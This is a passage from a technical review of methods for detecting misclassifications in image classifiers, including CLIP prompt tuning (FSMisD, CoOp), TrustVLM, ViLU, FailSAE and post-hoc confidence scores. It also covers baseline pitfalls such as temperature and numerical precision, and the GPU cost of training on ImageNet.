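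The orthogonalisation loss acts on the negative prompts, which aren't used in the final predictions, so it can only help by changing where the negative loss pushes the class prompts. If the negative prompts all drifted to the same place, they might push every class in one direction, and spreading them out would prevent this. Zeng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that diverse negative prompts cover more of the feature space, but a difference of 0.29 points in single runs isn't enough to show whether it is right.

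How the pseudo-errors are made also matters. Blanking out parts of the image instead of cropping it gave an AUROC of 82.18%, and using Gaussian noise gave 81.90%. Both are below the 82.41% from cross-entropy alone.

One possible reason for the small gains is that the least similar crop may contain no object at all, such as a patch of grass from a photo of a tiger, whereas real errors usually involve an object that resembles the wrong class. Training on such crops should help more with images that belong to no known class. It did on four datasets of such images, where FSMisD had an average out-of-distribution AUROC of 91.30% and CoOp 89.66%. This 1.64-point lead is about seven times FSMisD's lead in misclassification detection with 16 images per class.

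### The temperature of the zero-shot baseline

Adaptation seems to achieve far more when compared with zero-shot CLIP, for which Zeng and colleagues report an AUROC of 69.69%. CoOp trained on one image per class reaches 81.58%, almost 12 points higher, although accuracy rises by less than two points, from 66.72% to 68.59%. It would be surprising if so little training improved the ranking that much.

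The likely cause is the temperature. Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 by default, while CLIP's pre-training arrived at a value of about 0.01. Changing T never changes which class has the highest similarity, so accuracy stays the same. But it can change the order in which MSP ranks the images. Let d be the amount by which a class falls short of the top similarity, with d = 0 for the top class. Dividing the softmax through by its largest term gives

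MSP = 1 / Σ exp(−d/T), summed over all classes.

At T = 0.01, a class that is 0.01 behind adds 0.37 to the sum, and one that is 0.10 behind adds only 0.00005. The score therefore depends almost entirely on close rivals. At T = 1 the same two classes add 0.99 and 0.90, so a near tie counts for hardly more than a distant alternative. Since exp(−d) is roughly 1 − d for small d, MSP with 1,000 classes becomes approximately

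(1 + top similarity − average similarity) / 1,000.

This hardly depends on the runner-up, which is only one of 1,000 classes in the average. The probabilities also become tiny. Even if the top class had a similarity of 1 and all the others −1, MSP would be about 0.7%.

Two invented images show how the order can reverse.

| | Top similarity | Runner-up | Other 998 classes | MSP at T = 0.01 | MSP at T = 1 |
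|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 73.1% | 0.1161% |
| Image B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 99.7% | 0.1139% |

Image A's top two classes are nearly tied, and the lower temperature rightly gives it lower confidence than image B. At T = 1, image A gets the higher confidence because its top similarity is further above the average.

Two other groups have measured zero-shot CLIP with the same image encoder. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) uses the temperature from CLIP's pre-training and reports an AUROC of 81.0% and an FPR95 of 73.0% on ImageNet. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the temperature to 0.01 and reports 81.00% and 72.74%. Its table also lists maximum concept matching (MCM), a score from out-of-distribution detection, with an AUROC of 69.73% and an AURC of 206.72. Those figures are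 almost identical to the 69.69% and 207.12 of Zeng and colleagues' baseline. MCM and MSP use the same formula, the largest softmax probability over the class texts, so their rows in the table almost certainly differ only in temperature.

The figures for CoOp and FSMisD seem to come from a lower temperature than the zero-shot baseline, since CoOp with one image per class is within a point of zero-shot CLIP at a temperature of 0.01. If so, the comparison with the baseline combines the effects of adaptation and temperature. Against the 81.0% baseline at 0.01, FSMisD with 16 images per class gains about 2.1 points of AUROC instead of 13.4, and CoOp accounts for 1.8 of them. The gain in accuracy, from 66.7% to 72.0%, doesn't depend on temperature and is the better argument for prompt tuning.

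### Checking the prediction against other images

A user with 16 labelled images per class doesn't have to train anything. TrustVLM, the method of Dong and colleagues, passes those images through a second image encoder and averages the resulting vectors for each class to form a prototype. CLIP classifies a new image as usual. The confidence score is then

MSP + the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class.

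Dong and colleagues compare images with images because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, and some classes are easier to tell apart among the images. In their example of a dog and a seaplane, the margin between the two classes is 0.13 when images are compared with texts and 0.29 when they are compared with other images. If CLIP misclassifies a dog as a seaplane, the image should look unlike the seaplane prototype, which lowers the score.

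On ImageNet, with DINOv2 as the second encoder, TrustVLM has an AUROC of 83.38% and an FPR95 of 64.04%, compared with 81.00% and 72.74% for MSP. Both methods score the same CLIP predictions, so the improvement is entirely in detecting misclassifications. TrustVLM also beats FSMisD on both metrics with the same number of images per class. But its classifier is only 66.68% accurate, and its AURC of 132.10 is much worse than FSMisD's 100.56.

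Part of the benefit comes from adding another pre-trained model. Across ten specialised datasets, on subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images, MSP had an average AUROC of 82.20%. TrustVLM reached 84.71% with CLIP's own image encoder and 86.98% with DINOv2 instead. The similarity to the prototype alone averaged only 77.15%, so neither half of the score is enough without the other.

The choice of images can matter when there are very few. On Flowers102, a dataset of 102 flower species, three random selections of one image per class gave AUROCs between 93.53% and 94.02%. With four images per class, three selections gave AUROCs within 0.07 points of each other. The 0.49-point spread with one image per class is larger than FSMisD's lead over CoOp at any size, though it comes from a different method and a much smaller dataset.

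Dong and colleagues also let the prototypes help choose the class. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 70.58% but lowered AUROC to 78.82%, below plain MSP on the original predictions. CoOp does better on both measures with 16 images per class, at 71.44% and 82.83%, so prompt tuning still seems the better use of the images if accuracy matters. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that zero-shot CLIP classifies badly, the prototypes raised accuracy from 42.10% to 83.56%. AUROC fell from 85.48% to 74.87%, but AURC improved from 303.79 to 72.96 because there were far fewer errors.

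### Learning to predict CLIP's errors

ViLU, a method from Lafon and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a second network to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The design resembles ConfidNet's, but ViLU's second network has plenty of errors to learn from. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels and gets about a third of the images wrong, so the ImageNet training set provides several hundred thousand errors.

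The second network receives three vectors:

- the image vector,
- the text vector of the class that CLIP predicted,
- a summary of all the class texts, weighted by their relevance to the image.

ViLU computes the summary with cross-attention. It multiplies the image vector by one learned matrix and each text vector by another, then takes the dot products of the results and applies a softmax to get a weight for each text vector. The summary is the weighted sum of the text vectors after each is multiplied by a third matrix. It can reflect that a picture of an ocean liner also fits "container ship". A small four-layer network then turns the three vectors into a probability p that CLIP is wrong.

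The training loss for each image is

−[w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if CLIP is wrong and 0 if it is right. The weight w makes up for errors being rarer than correct answers. It is log(1 + right/wrong), counted over the current batch, which simplifies to minus the logarithm of the batch's error rate. At an error rate of 5% the weight is 3.0, but at 38%, roughly that of the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet, it is 0.97. Lafon and colleagues report that weighting raised AUROC on ImageNet from 88.6% to 89.5%. A weight so close to 1 should change very little, and the difference may instead reflect variation between runs.

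Most of the improvement comes from including the predicted class. With ViT-B/32, a network that received only the image vector had an AUROC of 78.7%, below MSP's 80.8%. Adding the text vector of the predicted class raised it to 88.8%, and cross-attention raised it to 89.5%. This makes sense because whether a prediction is wrong depends on the predicted class as well as the image.

The table sets ViLU beside the other methods on ImageNet, all with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

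| Method | Labelled images per class | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, T = 1 | none | 66.72 | 69.69 | 81.52 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, T = 0.01 | none | 66.68 | 81.00 | 72.74 |
| CoOp | 16 | 71.44 | 82.83 | 69.44 |
| FSMisD | 16 | 72.01 | 83.07 | 67.65 |
| TrustVLM | 16 | 66.68 | 83.38 | 64.04 |
| ViLU | up to 1,300 | as zero-shot | 90.3 | 44.2 |

ViLU's lead is too large to be explained by chance or temperature, but it requires many more labels. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 80 times as many as FSMisD uses with 16 per class. Lafon and colleagues found that ViLU needs about 2.5% of those images to beat zero-shot CLIP's own confidence. That is roughly 32 images per class, twice the most that FSMisD uses.

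ViLU has a higher AUROC but may not make the better system overall, because CLIP's predictions are still less accurate than FSMisD's. If each system accepted 95% of its correct predictions on the 50,000 validation images, and CLIP's accuracy were 66.68%, ViLU would accept about 39,000 predictions, of which 19% would be wrong. FSMisD would accept about 43,700, of which 22% would be wrong, but it would also accept about 2,500 more correct predictions than ViLU. AURC would allow a fairer comparison, but Lafon and colleagues report only AUROC and FPR95. One could also use labels for the whole training set to improve the classifier itself, which would leave fewer errors to detect.

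ViLU loses most of its advantage without labelled images from the target task. Lafon and colleagues trained it on CC12M, about 12 million captioned web images, and applied it unchanged to 12 other datasets. Its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for CLIP's own confidence, and on a dataset of car models ViLU was worse, at 84.1% versus 73.4%. Its large gains on ImageNet therefore seem to depend on learning which ImageNet classes CLIP confuses.

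### Looking for signs of failure inside CLIP

A more recent method, *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026), is designed to explain errors as well as detect them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a long list of activations, most of them zero. Each entry in the list is meant to stand for a recognisable concept, such as a pool table or a monarch butterfly. FailSAE takes the vectors that the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder produces for the different parts of an image. It expands each vector into 49,152 activations, averages them over the image and keeps the 300 largest. A five-layer network then sorts the prediction into one of four groups: correct, an error on a normal image, an error on a corrupted image, or an error caused by an adversarial attack (a deliberate change to the image that misleads the classifier).

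Training has three stages. The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct CLIP's internal vectors from as few activations as possible. It then stays fixed while the second network learns to predict failures, and finally both train together. The last two stages each use a random 5% of a large set of labelled successes and failures. Without the final stage, AUROC on ImageNet drops from 81.4% to 70.2%, so the concepts the autoencoder finds by itself do not reveal errors very well.

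The full method has an AUROC of 81.4 ± 0.3% and an FPR95 of 64.6 ± 0.9% on ImageNet over three runs. SuperMentor, the strongest of the four alternatives Ma and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 77.6 ± 0.4% and an FPR95 of 70.4 ± 1.2%. These figures aren't comparable with those for FSMisD or ViLU, because the test set mixes normal images with corrupted and attacked ones. An attack can make CLIP very confident in a wrong answer, which would hurt MSP, but it may also leave traces that a trained detector finds easily. Ma and colleagues didn't compare FailSAE with MSP, so their results don't show whether it improves on CLIP's own confidence.

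The results also vary with the model. AUROC on ImageNet was 75.0% with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and 70.9% with the larger ViT-L/14, whereas ViLU did better with ViT-L/14 than with either smaller encoder.

FailSAE provides information that a single score cannot. Among the 1,000 concepts that images activated most often, 703 were specific to a class when CLIP classified an image correctly, but only 586 were when it misclassified a normal image. The rest were ambiguous or concerned the style of the picture. For attacks that add a disruptive patch to an image, Ma and colleagues masked one region at a time and checked whether the predicted chance of a correct answer rose. Masking the region found this way corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by patches on ImageNet.

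## Using the confidence of the classifier as it stands

Retraining and prompt tuning are both based on the idea that a classifier's own confidence isn't good enough. The third approach computes a post-hoc score from the outputs of a well-trained classifier without changing its weights. This adds almost no computation to an ordinary prediction, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. Many ImageNet classifiers are free to download, so researchers have tested post-hoc scores on hundreds of them.

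Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel established maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). If the softmax probabilities were the true probabilities of each class given the image, no other score could rank predictions better. In practice they are estimates, so other scores may improve on MSP.

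### One prediction, scored six ways

A classifier with K classes produces K raw outputs, called logits, z₁ to z_K. Softmax turns them into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the temperature T is 1 unless someone changes it. MSP uses only the largest probability. Two other scores use all of them:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Gini index = 1 − Σ pₖ².

The entropy and the Gini index of the classifier's predicted probabilities are both zero when one class has all the probability, and they grow as it spreads out, so a high value means low confidence. DOCTOR, a method that Granese and colleagues published in 2021, computes g = Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and uses (1 − g)/g as its score. This ranks predictions in the same order as the Gini index, which is 1 − g. A second version of DOCTOR ranks them in the same order as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

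In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva propose normalising the logits instead. They subtract the mean logit m and divide by a norm of order q:

score = (largest logit − m) / (Σ |zₖ − m|^q)^(1/q).

They choose q, usually a whole number up to 10, by trying each value on some labelled images.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives "tiger" a logit of 8, "lion" a logit of 6, and each of the other 998 classes a logit of 0.

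| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | 68.0% |
| MSP, T = 0.5 | 98.2% |
| Entropy, T = 1 | 2.39 |
| Gini index, T = 1 | 0.529 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 2 |
| Normalised largest logit, q = 5 | 0.958 |

At T = 1, "lion" gets 9.2% of the probability. The 998 other classes share 22.8% and account for 80% of the entropy, although none of them is a plausible answer. If their logits were −2 instead of 0, MSP would rise from 68.0% to 84.7%, even though the choice between tiger and lion would be just as hard. At T = 0.5, the same change moves MSP only from 98.19% to 98.20%. Normalisation has a similar effect, because taking the fifth power makes the small logits negligible.

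Normalisation also cancels the temperature, since dividing every logit by T scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The temperature setting that weakened the zero-shot CLIP baseline would therefore not have affected this score.

With only two classes, MSP, entropy and the Gini index always rank predictions in the same order, and temperature can't change it.

### Learning which classes get confused

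None of these scores depends on which classes share the probability. If a classifier gives "tiger" 70%, "lion" 28% and "car" 2%, swapping the probabilities of "lion" and "car" would not change the scores. But a classifier that often mistakes lions for tigers is more likely to be wrong when "lion" has the 28%.

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, introduce Rel-U, which learns a weight dᵢⱼ for every pair of classes. The score is

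Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ,

and a high value means that the prediction is probably wrong. If every pair of different classes had a weight of 1, this would be the Gini index. Suppose instead that the weight is 1 for tiger and lion and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The first prediction then scores 0.396 and the second 0.068.

Finding the weights requires no gradient training. Apart from a constant factor, the weight for two different classes is

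dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ · average of pᵢpⱼ over errors − (1 − λ) · average of pᵢpⱼ over correct predictions),

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A pair gets a large weight if the two classes share probability more often in errors than in correct predictions. The averages come from a few hundred to a few thousand labelled predictions.

Dadalto and colleagues tested Rel-U on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks and five training methods. It had the best FPR95 in 11 of the 20 combinations, but AUROC was similar for all the scores they compared. They also tuned λ, the temperature and a small change to the input image for Rel-U, whereas plain MSP has nothing to tune. Rel-U could be hard to scale, because the number of class pairs grows from 45 with 10 classes to 499,500 with 1,000. A few thousand labelled predictions would give very little information about most ImageNet pairs.

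### Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

Researchers had evaluated error detection at ImageNet scale well before 2025. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) criticized earlier work on uncertainty for focusing on small datasets. They built an ImageNet-scale test-bed with eight training algorithms and six uncertainty measures, and found that ensembles of ordinary classifiers were one of the two best options.

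The largest study, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC of MSP ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. On CIFAR-10 it was between 92% and 94%. More than half of the ImageNet classifiers therefore had a higher AUROC than FSMisD's 83.07%, but these classifiers had learned from the full set of ImageNet labels.

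The best classifier was a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with an AUROC of 88.5%. If a threshold keeps only the 47% of its predictions with the highest confidence, 99% of those are right. The worst was EfficientNet-V2-XL, which is about 85.6% accurate overall but can't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.

The way a classifier was trained can matter more than its size. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's outputs, almost always raised AUROC, even when the other network's own AUROC was poor. Pre-training on a larger image collection tended to lower AUROC slightly, although in eight pairs of vision transformers it raised AUROC by an average of 0.16 points. Plex L, a transformer pre-trained on four billion images and designed for good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ready-made vision transformers had a higher AUROC, including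 two with no more than 36 million parameters.

Only three of the seven training recipes for vision transformers gave excellent rankings. Galil and colleagues could not explain why, and they name batch size as the only remaining candidate. The good recipes used batches of 4,096 images and the others used at most 2,048. But their table of settings shows at least three other differences that fully separate the two groups. The good recipes all used dropout without CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion, while the other four used CutMix without dropout. The good recipes also had a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, at 3.4 epochs against 5 or more. All three good recipes used label smoothing, which harmed detection on CIFAR, so label smoothing alone can't explain the poor rankings. Seven recipes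 are too few to identify the cause, but mixed labels are at least as plausible an explanation as small batches.

Galil and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout on 11 networks, averaging 30 passes per image. AUROC fell on every network, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. However, they scored the averaged outputs by entropy and the ordinary outputs by MSP. On VGG16, AUROC fell by 1.66 points. Cattelan and Silva found that entropy was 1.05 points worse than MSP on that network without dropout passes, so more than half of the loss there may come from the choice of score.

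### Repairing a poor ranking after training

Cattelan and Silva wanted to know whether classifiers like EfficientNet-V2-XL really lack the information to detect their errors. They took 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning each score and 45,000 for testing it. They repeated this ten times. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, for two of the classifiers.

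| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.32 | 86.60 |
| Gini index (DOCTOR) | 76.68 | 86.45 |
| Entropy | 68.90 | 85.55 |
| Largest logit | 63.46 | 78.83 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 86.04 | 84.76 |
| MSP with tuned temperature | 86.06 | 86.61 |
| Normalised largest logit | 87.40 | 85.52 |

Normalisation raises the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by ten points without changing any of its predictions. With MSP, at least 5% of the classifier's accepted predictions were wrong at every threshold, but with normalisation it can reach 98% accuracy at 55.3% coverage. Using the gap between the top two logits gives most of the same improvement and requires no tuning. On VGG16, however, MSP does about as well as any alternative, and normalisation makes the ranking worse.

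Normalisation gave a worthwhile improvement on 58 of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping MSP for the other 26, which one can identify by comparing the two scores on the tuning images. If the classifiers that keep MSP are counted as having zero improvement, normalisation lowered their rescaled AURC by 0.069 on average, compared with 0.058 for MSP with a tuned temperature. DOCTOR's Gini score didn't improve any of the 84 by more than 0.01 unless they also tuned its temperature.

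Choosing q takes few labels. With only 500 tuning images, one for every two classes, normalisation still gave an average improvement of 0.067. Fixing q at 6 for every classifier gave 0.068, so labels are useful mainly for deciding whether to normalise.

The repair can change which classifier is the better choice. Version 1.3 of MNASNet, a small network, is wider and more accurate than version 1.0, at 76.5% against 73.5%, but its AURC with MSP is worse, at 97.2 thousandths against 80.1. Normalisation lowers the wider network's AURC to 67.5, while the narrower one keeps MSP and stays at 80.1. Across all 84 classifiers, ranking by AURC after repair gave almost exactly the same order as ranking by accuracy. Someone choosing a ready-made classifier can therefore start with the most accurate one and repair its confidence if necessary.

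In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, classifiers that gave many predictions a probability close to 1 usually ranked their errors well. The ones that needed repair were underconfident. Like the classifier in the tiger example, they gave too much probability to classes that were never plausible. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing, blending images and other training methods that soften the labels cause this. They had expected normalisation to work by reducing overconfidence, which is also the starting point for many retraining methods.

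This could also explain why temperature scaling helped so little on CIFAR but improved many ImageNet classifiers. Scaling corrects underconfidence with a temperature below 1 and overconfidence with one above 1. In the study of 523 classifiers, those with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to lose AUROC. The CIFAR networks were trained with plain cross-entropy, so they were probably overconfident and had less to gain from a lower temperature.

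### A ready-made ViT-B/16

Most of the CLIP experiments use ViT-B/16 as the image encoder, and Cattelan and Silva report results for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same architecture. Its accuracy is 81.08%, and its AURC with MSP is 59.0, or about 0.23 on the rescaled AURC. EfficientNet-B2 has nearly the same accuracy and rescaled AURC, and its AUROC is 85.1%, so the AUROC of the ViT-B/16 classifier should also be about 85%.

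| Classifier with a ViT-B/16 encoder | Accuracy | AURC (thousandths) | Rescaled AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMisD, 16 images per class | 72.01 | 100.56 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary ImageNet training, MSP | 81.08 | 59.0 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary ImageNet training, normalised | 81.08 | 47.4 | 0.17 |
| Sharpness-aware training, MSP | 80.22 | 48.8 | 0.16 |

With MSP, the ordinary classifier ranks its errors about as well as FSMisD, and its AURC is lower almost entirely because it is more accurate. After normalisation, it also ranks its errors clearly better. The comparison favours the ordinary classifier because it learned from more than a million labelled images, whereas FSMisD used 16,000. Someone who needs to recognise ImageNet's classes can download a classifier that has already been trained this way, but no such classifier is available to someone with a new set of classes and 16 labelled images of each.

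The last row is for a classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, one of the two parts of FMFP. Its confidence needs no correction, and its AURC is much better than that of the ordinary classifier with MSP. But normalising the ordinary classifier's logits gives a slightly better AURC still. The two training recipes differ in several other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much sharpness-aware minimisation contributed.

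### Nine scores on medical images

A hospital usually can't download a classifier for its own task, but it can use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of one it trains itself. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compares MSP with eight other confidence scores on six medical image datasets, and none of the other eight consistently outperformed it. The images include tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina, at resolutions from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels.

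The alternatives include ConfidNet, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. Only DOCTOR required as little training and computation as MSP. Each of the others needed special training, a further fitting step or more computation per image.

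Two of the six tasks, detecting signs of pneumonia and serious diabetic eye disease, have only two classes. DOCTOR can't outperform MSP there, because both scores produce the same ranking. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, about 156 of them for testing, so a few errors could decide which score came first. The result is therefore good evidence against expecting a reliable gain from these methods, but it doesn't show that they never help. Bernhardt and colleagues also write that temperature scaling can't affect failure detection, which is true for the two-class tasks but not in general, as the ImageNet results show.

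### Baselines weakened by arithmetic

MSP can also look worse than it is because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that on data derived from ImageNet, computing the softmax with 32-bit numbers cut a vision transformer's AUROC from 94.35% to 88.88%. This 5.47-point loss is larger than any gain FMFP had over MSP on CIFAR.

In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes have a combined probability below about 0.00000003, which is half the gap between 1 and the next number below it. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17.3. An image with a lead of 18 and another with a lead of 30 then get the same score, although the second prediction is probably safer. AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong prediction as half a correctly ordered pair, so many ties near the top can lower it considerably.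 Lower temperatures make the problem worse because a smaller lead is enough, about 8.7 at T = 0.5.

With 64-bit numbers the lead has to reach about 37 before MSP rounds to 1. Another solution is to compute

largest logit − log Σ exp(zₖ), summed over all the other classes k.

This equals log(MSP / (1 − MSP)), so it ranks predictions in the same order as MSP at T = 1 but isn't capped at 1.

The paper that introduced DOCTOR may contain a related error. It reports different results for MSP and one version of DOCTOR, even though the two rank predictions identically. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the results differ because Granese and colleagues tested too few thresholds. It is therefore worth checking the temperature, numerical precision and thresholds before crediting a new method that beats MSP by a few points.

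### Confident errors

No score that depends only on the logits can separate a wrong prediction from a correct one with the same logits. For example, if a classifier calls a lion a tiger with a probability of 99.9%, MSP will rank that error among the safest predictions.

Dadalto and colleagues give overconfident errors as a reason to replace entropy and the Gini index with Rel-U. But Rel-U sets the weight of each class with itself to zero, so its score cannot exceed the Gini index multiplied by the largest weight. When nearly all the probability goes to one class, the Gini index is close to zero, and so is Rel-U. Rel-U can therefore reorder predictions that are somewhat uncertain, but it can do little to separate errors from correct predictions when the classifier is completely confident.

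Even the best of the 523 classifiers makes such errors. At 47% coverage and 99% accuracy, it would accept about 23,500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and get about 235 of them wrong. Lowering coverage further to catch those errors would mean that a person has to check more than half of all predictions.

More recent methods add information that the logits don't contain. TrustVLM uses a second image encoder, and ViLU is trained on CLIP's errors on labelled images. In the 2025 comparisons, both ranked CLIP's ImageNet predictions better than MSP did.

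## What training from scratch costs at ImageNet scale

Zeng and colleagues object to the "unbearable computational overhead" of training from scratch, but they did not time any retrained method on ImageNet. It is possible to estimate the bill without them, because the computation in a set of experiments is a product of six numbers:

images × epochs × computation per image × gradient computations per update × seeds × settings tried.

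Seeds are repeated runs that differ only in their random choices. Settings are the values a researcher tries for things like the learning rate or the weight of an extra loss.

### Counting the computation

The first two numbers give the image passes, meaning how many times the network processes a training image.

| Training run | Images | Epochs | Image passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from scratch | 50,000 | 200 | 10 million |
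| ImageNet from scratch | 1,281,167 | 200 | 256 million |
| FSMisD on ImageNet, 4 images per class | 4,000 | 30 | 120,000 |
| FSMisD on ImageNet, 16 images per class | 16,000 | 30 | 480,000 |

The FSMisD rows leave out the extra crops that it takes from each image.

The computation per image follows from the sizes of a network's layers. A typical early layer of ResNet110 applies 3 × 3 filters at 32 × 32 positions, with 16 input channels and 16 output channels, which takes 32 × 32 × 16 × 16 × 9 multiplications, or about 2.4 million. Later layers have a quarter of the positions but four times as many channel pairs, so they need the same number. With 108 such layers, the network needs about 0.25 billion multiplications per CIFAR image. ResNet-50, the usual test network for ImageNet, needs about 4.1 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph, or 16 times as many. Training on ImageNet also takes 25.6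 times as many image passes, so the full run needs roughly 410 times the computation of the CIFAR run.

That ratio depends heavily on which network is trained on CIFAR. A 28-layer wide residual network with ten times the usual number of channels needs about 5 billion multiplications per CIFAR image, more than ResNet-50 needs per ImageNet image. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes only about 20 times as much computation as training that wide network on CIFAR.

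The second gradient in FMFP's sharpness-aware steps doubles the total, while CRL adds almost nothing per epoch.

### GPU-hours and prices

In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with ordinary PyTorch. The run on four A100 GPUs used about 25 kWh, calculated from the 6.7 kWh, or 27% of the total, used by processors outside the GPUs. Their ResNet-50 runs used 0.27 to 0.31 kWh per GPU-hour (one GPU working for one hour), so this run took about 80 to 92 GPU-hours, and 200 epochs would take 160 to 184. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 20 epochs of ResNet-50 took 15 hours on one L40S GPU, a similar rate that is equivalent to 150 hours for 200 epochs.

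Other reported times, in GPU-hours, differ by a factor of almost a hundred. In *FFCV* (2023), Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to 75% accuracy in 20 minutes on eight A100s, or about 2.7 GPU-hours. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), training ResNet-50 took about ten days on one H100, even though the H100 is newer and faster than the A100.

Much of that speed comes from preparing the images faster. On the same eight-GPU machine, the standard PyTorch loader took about 75 seconds to read all the ImageNet images, but about 1,200 seconds to read, decode, crop and flip them. Adding training hardly changed the total, because the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for images. Leclerc and colleagues estimate that training could run up to 30 times faster if the images were always ready. Their software stores the images in a single file, decodes some of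 them in advance and compiles the processing steps to machine code. They also started training with images 160 pixels wide and moved to 192 pixels three quarters of the way through.

When data loading is slow, sharpness-aware training also adds less time than the formula suggests, because its second gradient reuses the images loaded for the first. If the GPUs need only about 40 of every 1,200 seconds, the second gradient adds 40 seconds, or about 3%. Training time doubles only when the GPUs are always busy. Huber and colleagues' A100s may not always have been busy either, since their power use kept dropping back to a baseline, which the researchers suspect was due to data loading.

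The AI Infrastructure Index lists H100 rental at $1.87 to $6.15 per hour in March 2026, depending on the provider. Spheron's *Best GPU for LLM Training* (2026) puts an H100 at about 2.75 times the price of an A100 on the company's marketplace in August. Dividing by that ratio gives roughly $0.68 to $2.24 per hour for an A100. The conversion is crude because the ratio comes from one vendor, and A100 prices at the other providers may not follow it.

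| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leclerc and colleagues, fast recipe | 2.7 on A100s | $2–6 |
| Huber and colleagues, 100 epochs | 80–92 on A100s | $54–206 |
| *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* | 240 on an H100 | $450–1,480 |

At Huber and colleagues' training speed, an ordinary 200-epoch run would cost about $110 to $410. If sharpness-aware steps doubled the training time, the run would cost $220 to $820. Three seeds would then cost $650 to $2,470, and three seeds for each of five settings would cost $3,300 to $12,300.

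"Unbearable" is hard to defend as a description of the cost of a single run, and it was already doubtful in 2018. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) reported a cost of $25 for ImageNet and $0.26 for CIFAR-10. Stanford DAWN's results table includes ResNet-50 runs from 2018 and 2019 that cost between $19 and $82. These were competition entries that stopped at a fixed accuracy (for ImageNet, the correct class among the top five guesses for 93% of images), so they cost less than a full research run.

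The extra cost of better error detection may be smaller still. A company that trains its own classifier has to pay for an ordinary run anyway, so CRL would add very little, and FMFP would add at most the cost of a second run.

### How long prompt tuning takes

Prompt tuning uses far fewer images, but each image pass takes more GPU time. *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that CoOp took 7.5 hours on one A100 to train on ImageNet with 16 images per class for 200 epochs, or 3.2 million image passes at about 8.4 milliseconds each. Huber and colleagues' ResNet-50 needed 2.2 to 2.6 milliseconds of GPU time per pass, even though training updated all of its weights.

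CoOp is slow because its learned vectors are part of the input to CLIP's text encoder. Every update changes the input for all 1,000 classes, so the encoder has to process them all again, and the gradient has to pass back through the whole encoder to reach the vectors. Tip-Adapter-F, another way of adapting CLIP, computes the encoder's outputs once and trains on top of them. It trained for 20 epochs in 4.8 minutes and reached 65.45% accuracy, compared with 62.95% for CoOp, though accuracy alone does not show how well it would separate its errors from its correct predictions.

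If FSMisD processed each image as fast as CoOp does, its 30 epochs would take about 17 minutes with four images per class and a little over an hour with 16. The real times are probably longer because FSMisD also uses extra crops and negative prompts. Even so, an ordinary 200-epoch ImageNet run would take roughly 150 times as long as FSMisD with 16 images per class.

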